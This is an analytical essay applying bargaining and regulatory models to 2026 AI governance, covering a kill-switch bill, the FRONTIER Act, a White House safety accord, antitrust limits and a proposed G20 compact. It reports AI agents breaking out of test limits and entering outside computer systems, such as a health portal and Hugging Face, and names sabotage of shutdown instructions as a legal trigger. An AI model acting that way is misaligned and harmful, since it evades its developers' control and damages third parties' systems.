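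Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so the company expects to lose 50. If safety controls costing 20 cut that chance to 10%, the company expects to lose 20 + 10 = 30. The company is better off adopting the controls voluntarily, and the public gets some controls without having to lobby for them.

If a law would cost a company 100 and controls cost 20, the controls are worth it only if they cut the chance of a law by more than 20 percentage points. If that chance was only one in ten, no company would spend 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. But it might spend 2 on a vague promise that cut the chance to one in twenty, because its total expected loss, including the promise, would fall to 7. Companies therefore tend to offer cheap promises when a law is unlikely.

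When several companies face the same law, each would also like the others to do the work of preventing it. Suppose six companies each spend 20 and contribute equally to cutting the chance of the law from one in two to one in ten. A company that drops out saves 20, while the chance of the law rises by less than 7 percentage points. All six have this incentive, and if they all drop out, each expects to lose 50 again. A public signing ceremony may help, because legislators can see which companies stayed away and write the law with them in mind.

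Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, and found that firms reduced emissions more where the threat was greater. But the risks of an AI model are harder to measure than chemical releases, so a legislator who cannot tell good controls from bad ones may be satisfied with either.

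### The threat from Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, members of the House introduced two bills. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

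The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability after certain events. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might first tell the company to disable a single capability. The bill covers only companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It might therefore not cover an unreleased prototype, like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.

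The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, does cover models that a developer uses only internally. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, started work on it before the break-in. They released a 269-page draft of a much broader law on 4 June and then split it up, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill as introduced. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, pay for an independent audit each year, and report serious safety incidents to the government. An outside body, licensed by the government and given access to unredacted records, would continuously assess the very largest developers. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

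The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The power to suspend models would give the US government the threat it lacked after the Hugging Face break-in.

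In return, companies would get relief from state laws. The bill would bar states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents this as a way to prevent a patchwork of rules. California, New York and Illinois already had such laws. If complying with several state laws costs a company 60 and complying with a single federal law would cost it 50, the company should want Congress to act. The advocacy group ARI objected that the limit on the states had no end date and that developers themselves would decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it.

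In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in the year, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). But President Trump had ruled out federal regulation, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes. In mid-September the FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing, though Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought a vote in December was possible. The companies could therefore expect no federal law before the November elections, and probably a presidential veto if Congress did pass one.

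### The testing talks

A White House executive order in early June gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. In the same week, OpenAI published a proposal for federal legislation. It recommended "reverse federalism", which meant writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

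The officials finished on time and briefed the companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. The White House then declined to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

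Talking to only a few large companies avoids many possible vetoes, but it makes the agreement harder to extend to others. A company that the White House has not briefed cannot easily decide whether to join. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Secrecy also makes the arrangement less useful for heading off a law, because voters and legislators cannot give companies credit for promises they have never seen.

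### What six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, was public. Trump signed it with six executives on 29 September 2026 and posted it on social media. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The accord commits the companies to four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will make sure that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

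*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the clause on hacking follows incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in the preceding months.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It has no penalties or means of enforcement, as NDTV Profit (2026) observed, and it does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to tell a government or a victim about an incident, so Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner under the accord.

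Critics attacked the idea of self-regulation as well as the wording. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in it after the hacking incidents, according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about AI's dangers. Hürriyet Daily News reported that even Musk, who signed, described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", though he thought this better than each company grading its own.

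### Was it the lowest common denominator?

If the most reluctant party set the terms, some of the others should have been willing to accept more, and at least two were. About two weeks before the signing, OpenAI backed a legal requirement for independent audits, though not the whole FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

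The companies also made few new concessions. KIOS notes that they had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Outside auditing was also the least controversial part of the debate in Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported it.

But the most reluctant party may have been Trump, who also signed the accord and opposed regulation more openly than any of the executives did. If he would accept only voluntary measures, it hardly mattered how far the companies were willing to go, and the result would look much the same as if one company had refused to go further. Nobody has published drafts of the accord that would show who objected to what.

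In the audit example, the companies had to agree on one number, but the accord's wording is loose enough for each company to choose its own. One company can hire a strict auditor while another signs the same sentence and hires a lenient one. This makes agreement easy and does not hold the careful companies back, but it does not stop a rival from undercutting them.

Not everyone at the White House meeting had to agree, either. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, and gives no reason. Microsoft had taken part in the August testing talks. Signatories give up so little under an accord without penalties that they could tolerate a large company staying out.

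### Was it meant to forestall a law?

The timing fits this explanation. The signing came five weeks before the midterm elections and shortly before Obernolte hoped to have his hearing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, presented the accord as a sign that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. That message would make sense if the aim were to show that a law was unnecessary.

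However, the text leaves room for a law. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This sentence doesn't commit the companies to anything, but companies determined to avoid any law would have had little reason to include it. Amodei also later asked for legislation. In a November essay, he proposed risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports.

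The six signatories probably had different motives. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal rules of some kind, perhaps partly to escape differing state laws. The accord let Trump respond to voters' fears without imposing a regulation. In the model of self-regulation, the industry has a single view of the law, but here the companies clearly disagreed.

If anyone hoped the accord would head off a law, it has achieved little so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A new cross-party group of more than two dozen House members, with Moran among its leaders, plans to help write AI bills and to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen.

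Trahan has also made the FRONTIER Act less attractive to companies. Her revision of 19 November would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

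Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 seats in the Senate. If they all vote together, they can pass a bill in the House without Obernolte or any other Republican, but they need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The election changed what two of the three veto players want, but Trump is still the third. Dropping the relief from state laws may please Democrats but lose the Republican votes that a law would need.

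### What the companies have done since

At first the accord had no deadlines and nobody to follow up on it. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and deal with the industry, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter in mid-October. Nothing published at the time of the announcement gave the force the power to enforce the accord.

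The task force met the six companies on 3 December and obtained some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

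There is some evidence that the accord is a first step, but it consists of plans, and in early December all its deadlines had yet to pass. The deadlines make failure easier to see, since anyone can check in January whether Meta or xAI has named an auditor. It will be much harder to check whether the auditor saw enough to find anything wrong, unless the companies publish the terms of the engagement, as METR and Redwood Research promised to do after the Hugging Face break-in.

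Earlier pledges have a mixed record. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and others joined later. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after Trump's election in 2024, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only a few explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

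FedScoop also cites a summer 2024 review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on cybersecurity and on red-teaming, where testers attack a company's own models to find weaknesses. The companies had done less to report publicly what their systems could do or to let outsiders report problems. It is unclear whether the pledge caused even the security progress. If the pattern repeats, the companies will build internal controls, which they need anyway, and do less to let outsiders judge them.

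### Can rival companies agree among themselves?

The six signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. They have to be careful, because American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private parties harmed by one can sue for three times their losses.

Much of the accord carries little legal risk. A company that hires its own auditor has made no agreement with its rivals, and courts usually accept common safety standards if they leave companies free to compete. An agreement to delay new models or slow down research would be far riskier, because it would limit what the companies offer their customers. Amodei has called for a slowdown, but even if all six companies were willing to slow down together but not alone, they could not safely sign a contract to do so.

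Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that Congress had chosen competition and that the engineers could not defend their ban by calling competition itself harmful. The president's signature on the accord would not necessarily protect the companies either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the court held that officials' approval gives no immunity to an agreement that Congress has not authorized.

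These rules make cooperation on safety harder, but they also guard against companies agreeing to hold back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could do something similar with audits. If the six companies in the example agreed that nobody would accept an audit above 20, the most reluctant company would set the limit for all of them, and they would no longer have to compete on safety. An agreement to accept at least 20 would still let any company choose a stricter audit.

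Antitrust law makes a statute more useful to companies that want strict common rules. They may jointly ask Congress for one, since the law protects petitions to the government. Once the statute exists, each company must obey it separately. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law, though it would have to word the exemption carefully so that companies could agree on a minimum standard but not a maximum.

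### Coalitions of governments

Governments can make agreements that would be illegal between companies, but they have vetoes too. Any two governments can issue a joint appeal without anyone else's consent, as Finland and Norway did over AI at the United Nations, but the appeal doesn't bind anyone else.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public good.

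The G20 decides by consensus, so any member can block the compact, including the United States and China. Trump has dismissed the idea of international guardrails. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). As with the six companies, a deal that every member signs can only be as strict as the least willing member will accept.

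Burnham has suggested starting with fewer parties. In a September speech, he recalled that the G20 formed small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis to draft principles, which each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Small groups make drafting easier, but they don't remove the veto at the summit, and a country that signs the principles may still do little to carry them out.

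Britain could also negotiate each issue separately, because a government that blocks one may accept another. In the same speech, Burnham announced an alliance with the United States to protect critical infrastructure from AI threats, so the Trump administration does cooperate where it sees a shared danger. It could probably sign a general statement on human control too, but it would find independent checks of American developers much harder to accept. Dropping those checks to win an American signature would remove the compact's best means of establishing what happened in an incident.

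If the American government refuses, the other governments could go ahead without it. They would lack the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which has the most direct legal power over how those companies train and test their models. But they could still make outside checks and incident reports a condition for selling AI in their markets. A large group could do this more credibly than one country, since a developer can more easily give up one market than twenty. The American government could respond by restricting access to new models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos.

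Britain has some expertise to offer such a group. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of the equivalent American centre, which gets around $10 million a year. Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Smaller governments that cannot afford their own evaluators could adopt these standards without waiting for the Manchester summit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham conceded the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. But unless the law changes, the institute can test unreleased models only with their developers' permission, and no agreement between governments has yet removed that veto.

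## Where do models made for states fail to fit AI companies?

Fearon wrote about states that might go to war, and Putnam mostly about governments that negotiate with each other. An AI company has no army, can serve a country from abroad, and has to obey at least one country's laws, so five premises of the bargaining models need checking. Some models of bargaining between governments and companies explain parts of the 2026 cases better than the models made for states.

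### One side can change the law

The two states in Fearon's model are formal equals. Neither can pass laws for the other, and no court has authority over them. A government can legislate against a developer, prosecute its executives or seize its servers, but the developer can do none of this to the government.

The models allow for one side being stronger, but they fit poorly when a government can change the stakes during the talks. In the suspension example at the beginning, a court was equally likely to uphold a 70-day order or strike it down, and the possible deals ran from 20 to 50 days. Suppose parliament then passes a law that makes the order certain to stand. The government now expects the equivalent of 70 − 15 = 55 days from going to court, and the developer expects to lose 70 + 15 = 85. The range moves to 55–85 days, so none of the earlier deals is still possible.

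A defender of the models can answer that they don't require legal equality, only two parties that can each refuse a deal and harm the other. The models can count legal power, like any other kind of power, as part of what happens if there is no deal. The law also protects companies. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, an option Finland did not have against Stalin, and a court that holds both sides to their word removes part of the commitment problem.

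This defence works well for foreign governments, since Australia, for example, cannot seize servers in California. It works less well for a home government that can rewrite the rules, although the US Congress usually takes much longer to do so than an incident lasts.

### When neither side knows what happened

The theory of private information assumes that somebody knows the facts, but after an AI incident, nobody may know them. Neither OpenAI nor Australia knew about the Medicare breach for 54 days after it happened.

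In theory, shared ignorance should make a deal easier, because neither side has a secret to bluff about. In the earlier example, a court would order a remedy of 30 for clean records and 90 for damning ones, and a fight would cost each side 10. If neither side has read the records, both expect 60. The government will then accept anything above 50, and the developer will agree to anything below 70.

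Such a deal may not last. Neither side knows what happened at first, but the developer will read its logs first and soon know more than the government. If the two have settled on 60 and the logs turn out to be damning, the government will want to reopen the deal. The calculation also requires a list of what might have happened, with a probability for each possibility, which may be impossible to write after a new kind of incident.

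But even before a developer opens its logs, it knows things its victim doesn't, such as how closely it monitored its tests and how many it ran without safeguards. That is also private information, and it helps the developer guess what the logs contain. This is a better defense of Dye's disclosure model, which allows for a firm that has noticed nothing, than of Fearon's model. In the first days after an incident, one would expect the parties to ask for facts before remedies. Australia did so, but Delangue asked for $100 million in computing power within a week of Hugging Face's first talks with OpenAI.

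### Promises about how a model will act

A developer may be unable to keep a sincere promise that its agents will stay out of other people's computers, whereas a state that promises to withdraw its troops can order them home.

Suppose an agent breaks out of its limits in one in a million test runs, and the developer does five million runs a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of a year without a breach is less than 1%. OpenAI's test and training runs number in the billions, so even a tiny failure rate would matter.

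In Putnam's cases of involuntary defection, people at home refuse to go along with the deal. The negotiator can ask them beforehand what they would accept, offer them something for their support, and see how they vote. A developer may also break a deal involuntarily, when its model doesn't behave as the developer promised, but it cannot change the model's behavior with a side payment, and it may not find out for weeks that the promise has been broken.

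The government also finds it harder to judge a broken promise. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, a careless one has a 50% chance, and the government thinks a developer is equally likely to be either. If a breach occurs, the probability that the developer was careless rises to 5/6. If the government punishes every breach, one in six punishments will therefore fall on a careful developer, but if it forgives every breach, developers will have no reason to be careful.

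*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a 2026 paper, treats regulation as a game between a regulator and model providers. It represents each provider by a probability distribution over the evidence its model produces, which suits AI better than a simple choice between keeping and breaking a promise. In this game, providers can also combine different kinds of evidence to get around a rule.

The best answer to the objection is that a developer can promise things it does control, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet or telling a victim within a day. States also make promises about things they only partly control. At Bonn, Fukuda promised to aim for 7% growth, which no prime minister can order. The models work for promises like these, but they work badly for the White House Accord's clause on hacking, because no one could tell from a breach whether the company had tried to prevent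 it.

### A company at both levels

Putnam placed negotiators at one level and their constituents at the other, but a large American developer can be at both. It can be a constituent of the US government and a supplier to it, while also negotiating with foreign governments.

Suppose the United States and Australia negotiated a treaty on reporting AI incidents. OpenAI would lobby American senators over the treaty while discussing its own reporting with Australia and selling models to the Pentagon. If it promised Australia complete logs and some of them came from classified work, the US government could forbid it to share those logs, and so veto a deal that the government had not negotiated.

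Foreigners may not separate an AI company from its country. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, describes how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. They repeatedly linked the abilities of its maker, Google DeepMind, with those of the United States, even though DeepMind belonged to a company.

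Of the five premises, the separation of levels fits AI developers worst. Putnam's two-level game lets the levels influence each other, so it can accommodate a company that lobbies its own government about a foreign deal. It less easily accommodates a government that is also the company's customer. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), new federal procurement standards require irrevocable rights to use AI systems, and the federal government is choosing which companies will build the systems it depends on. In the Pentagon dispute, the government could punish Anthropic both as its customer and as its regulator.

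### What if nobody knows the no-deal outcome?

After the Medicare breach, the Australian government was not sure whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Government sources thought it unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing.

Uncertainty by itself need not prevent a deal, because each side can work with the average of the outcomes it expects. It can even help by widening the range of terms both sides would accept. In the suspension example, if both sides dislike the gamble of going to court as much as losing another 5 days, the range widens from 20–50 days to 15–55. Uncertainty becomes an obstacle when each side is confident that it would win.

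The talks may also have no clear point of failure. In the crises Fearon models, a state eventually attacks or backs down. If Australia and OpenAI had agreed on nothing in September, no ban or trial would have followed on a particular day. The government would have kept drafting its law while OpenAI kept selling its service. The crisis models fit the Pentagon's three-day ultimatum much better because both sides knew when it would expire and roughly what would follow.

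### Does a host government gain power over time?

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, describes the obsolescing bargain, in which a foreign company loses bargaining power after it invests in a country. At first, the government wants a mine or an oil field and the company could go elsewhere, so the company gets good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take the mine away, so the government can raise taxes, add conditions or even seize the property. Local firms may also have learned enough to take over.

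*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reports that the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s fits Vernon's account, but that companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and received nothing.

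The evidence for manufacturing is much weaker, particularly in high technology. A manufacturer's knowledge is hard to copy, and a host government that wants its next product has a reason to treat the manufacturer well. In Mexico, the government had the most power over foreign car makers before they entered the country. The car makers gained power afterwards, as local suppliers came to depend on them and the government hoped for more technology.

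An AI service delivered over the internet could follow the Mexican pattern in an extreme form. The developer may have a small local office and no factory, so the government has little to seize. When the service arrives, the government can still choose a rival service or do without one. A few years later, hospitals and ministries may have built their work around one model, and losing it would disrupt that work. Bargaining power then shifts towards the company, the opposite of what Vernon predicted. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) presents its advice to developing economies partly as a way to benefit from AI without depending more heavily on any single supplier.

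Data centres may make Vernon's prediction hold again. Suppose a developer expects to earn 120 from a data centre that costs 100 to build, and could recover only 60 by selling it and leaving. Before building, it will accept government demands that cost it up to 120 − 100 = 20. After building, it will accept demands that cost it up to 120 − 60 = 60. The government can demand 40 more because the developer cannot recover that much of what it spent. A developer that foresees this will not build unless the government first offers some guarantee.

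A government's leverage also depends on who owns the data centre. OpenAI planned to use a local partner's site in Sydney, so the partner would own some of the assets the government could threaten, though a long contract could still tie OpenAI to the site. Chips can be moved out of the country, unlike the building and its power connection. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a government that drives a developer away may soon be left with an obsolete data centre.

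The timing in Vernon's model fits Australia poorly so far. He would expect a government to be generous before construction and strict afterwards, but Australia was planning stricter AI rules while OpenAI and Anthropic were still waiting for clearance. Australia also wants data centres to supply their own energy and limit their water use, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A harder test will come once the data centres are running. Vernon's model will look much better if Australia then adds conditions that it did not mention when it approved them.

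Eden and colleagues keep Vernon's emphasis on goals, resources and constraints but drop the assumption that the host always gains. In their political bargaining model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, and their goals may overlap. The model suits Australia, where OpenAI has to deal with the government over copyright, data centres and incident reports at once. But because it is more flexible, it makes fewer firm predictions.

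Competition also complicates the relationship between a company and a government. Eden and Molot point out in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* that a second wave of foreign companies makes this relationship three-sided. For AI, a rival willing to build locally would give the government an alternative and weaken the first developer's bargaining position.

### Triangular diplomacy

In *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), a study of Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, John Stopford and Susan Strange argued that states increasingly compete for the means to create wealth and depend on companies to provide them. The opening chapter, *The New Diplomacy*, describes this dependence as mutual. Diplomacy then has three sides: states bargain with states, states with firms, and firms with firms. In *States, Firms and Diplomacy* (1992), Strange urged scholars of international relations to study the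 second and third as well as the first.

Their approach predicts that a dispute on one side of the triangle will spread to another. Britain once cut its import quota for Indonesian T-shirts, and Indonesia retaliated against a British company that had nothing to do with T-shirts, blocking the chemical plant it was building in the country. Stopford reports in *The growing interdependence between transnational corporations and Governments* that the dispute put £100 million of assets at risk over less than £5 million of annual trade.

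The European inquiries have the same structure. The Commission has to consider how Washington might retaliate, perhaps against an industry unrelated to AI. Putnam's model can account for this by treating failure to agree as worse for the Commission, but triangular diplomacy is a better guide to where to look for such retaliation. Triangular diplomacy also covers deals between firms, such as Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which changed who backed the victim.

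The approach describes connections but doesn't estimate how much each party will concede. Some of its premises are also out of date. Stopford and Strange thought that choices about industry and economic management were beginning to take priority over foreign and defence policy, but in the Pentagon dispute the US government was willing to damage one of its leading AI companies over the terms of military use. In *Revisiting Rival States* (2005), Stopford recalled that he and Strange had written when governments were offering companies generous incentives and saw the companies as basically benign. In 2026, governments still wanted AI investment but also worried about what the companies' products might do.

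### Punishment by steps

*Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) is about how a regulator should treat a company that may or may not cooperate. It recommends starting with persuasion and escalating only if that fails. The steps in Braithwaite's typical enforcement pyramid are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally loss of the licence. The regulator should also move back down the pyramid when the company improves.

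A regulator whose only punishment is drastic has trouble making credible threats. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* gives the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for most offences. In the earlier audit example, the government would back down because it would lose 10 by doing so and 15 by carrying out the ban. Suppose it could also impose a fine, losing only 3 to enforce it, and the developer would lose more from the fine than from the audit. The government would rather impose the fine than back down, so the developer accepts the audit.

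In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The reserve bank, for example, could take over other banks. Braithwaite suggested that these powers made persuasion work, but he acknowledged that the data could not show how effective the agencies were. Companies might have obeyed for other reasons.

The theory also draws on tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats, then retaliating, and then forgiving. Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, found that cooperation depends on companies caring enough about future encounters to give up a quick gain from evasion. A developer that expects the next two years to decide the race for advanced AI may not care enough. Tit-for-tat also requires the regulator to tell cheating from accidents,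 which is hard when even a careful developer's model may break the rules.

The Commission's conduct fits responsive regulation well, because it escalated one step at a time from voluntary briefings towards formal proceedings. The Pentagon jumped from negotiation almost to the top of the enforcement pyramid within days. Anthropic still refused, although the threat was real and the Pentagon carried it out.

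Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the government approves and enforces them. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, since developers would have to follow the risk plans they publish. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted citizens' groups to take part too, because a regulator that deals only with an industry may end up serving it.

Small governments may also be too weak to escalate alone. Braithwaite recommends in *Responsive regulation*, on his website, that poor countries escalate through networks. Australia is not poor, but it also looked for allies. Pearlman reports that it joined more than 20 other countries on 21 September in backing a call for control of the most advanced models.

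But escalation takes time. A regulator can reasonably start with a warning letter if the next incident will probably be another break-in at a statistics portal, but doing so could be reckless if the next incident might kill people.

### Regulation as a formal game

The simplest formal models predict when a company will obey a rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in crore (10 million Indian rupees). Complying costs a company 10 crore a year. If it doesn't comply, it saves that money but risks a fine of 250 crore and a loss of reputation worth 100 crore. With a 15% chance that a breach happens and the authorities catch it, breaking the rule costs 0.15 × 350 = 52.5 crore on average, so the company complies. It would comply as long as that chance was above 2.9%. When fines are this large, a regulator gains more from catching more offenders than from raising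 the fine. The Medicare portal's operators never noticed the intruder, so the chance of detection in such cases may be very low.

Rules can also change how companies behave towards each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. Both can pay to make the product safer.

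Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the units it adds. Without a law, each adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3. If a law requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 1.8 units, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 1.8. The developer's profit then rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product is less safe than it was without the law.

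A law that covers both companies can do much better. If the developer must add at least 1.2 units and the final product must reach 2.6, the developer earns 3.76 and the specialist 3.24. Both earn more than they would without the law, because each benefits from the other's extra work, which the law requires.

Tsoy (2026) did not find this backfire in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models several firms that compete for customers and bargain with one developer over fees. Minimum standards make the product safer in this model whether they apply to the developer or the firms, though very strict standards can reduce profits so much that the developer leaves the market. Since the two models give different results, a legislator should not assume that every weak rule backfires. The case for covering developers as well as the firms they supply is stronger, because Tsoy also found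 that a developer may spend too little on safety when those firms get much of the benefit.

Neither model applies directly to the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, which happened in tests before any specialist was involved. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between users and developers, finds that stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive. But the punishment in its model is fixed, so the model has no regulator who can bargain. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such work, lists the effect of public failures on developers' incentives as a question for future research.

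*AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a less mathematical model that also covers regulators' choices. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then tolerates the evasion or enforces the rule more strictly. A company can also withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China. Suppose complying would cost a company 10 and strict enforcement would cost it 30. The company will evade if it thinks the chance of strict enforcement is below one third, so a regulator with few staff encourages evasion even if it has strong legal powers.

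In this model, governments also compete with each other for investment. Lancieri and colleagues expect them to insist on their own rules where they care most and to cooperate only where both sides gain. The American alliance with Britain on critical infrastructure fits that forecast, and so does Trump's resistance to international guardrails. The model is less informative about the weeks after an incident, when the parties are arguing over logs and apologies.

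### Matching the models to the cases

The table matches the main features of the 2026 cases with the model that explains each best, and notes where that explanation is weak.

| Feature of the cases | Best explanation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Australia waited for OpenAI's briefing before criticizing it in public | Private information, since OpenAI held the evidence | For weeks, OpenAI did not know about the breach either |
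| OpenAI apologized to Australia although charges were unlikely | Political bargaining over several issues, including a planned data centre | Concern for its reputation could explain the apology too |
| The Pentagon let its talks with Anthropic lapse | Crisis bargaining with an outside option, OpenAI | The Pentagon returned to the talks days later |
| The Pentagon punished Anthropic as well as replacing it | Audience costs, after Anthropic refused in public | The two-level game does not cover a government that is also a customer |
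| The Commission moved from briefings to formal questions | Responsive regulation | The Commission may simply have been waiting for its powers to begin |
| The Commission had to consider American retaliation | Triangular diplomacy | It does not predict how much the Commission will concede |
| Six companies signed an accord without penalties | Veto players and self-regulation to avoid a law | Some signatories wanted a law |
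| Agents broke limits that their developers had set | None of the bargaining models; a simple model of accidents fits better | It does not explain why some developers monitor too little |

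## Which arrangements made before an incident would ease the bargaining?

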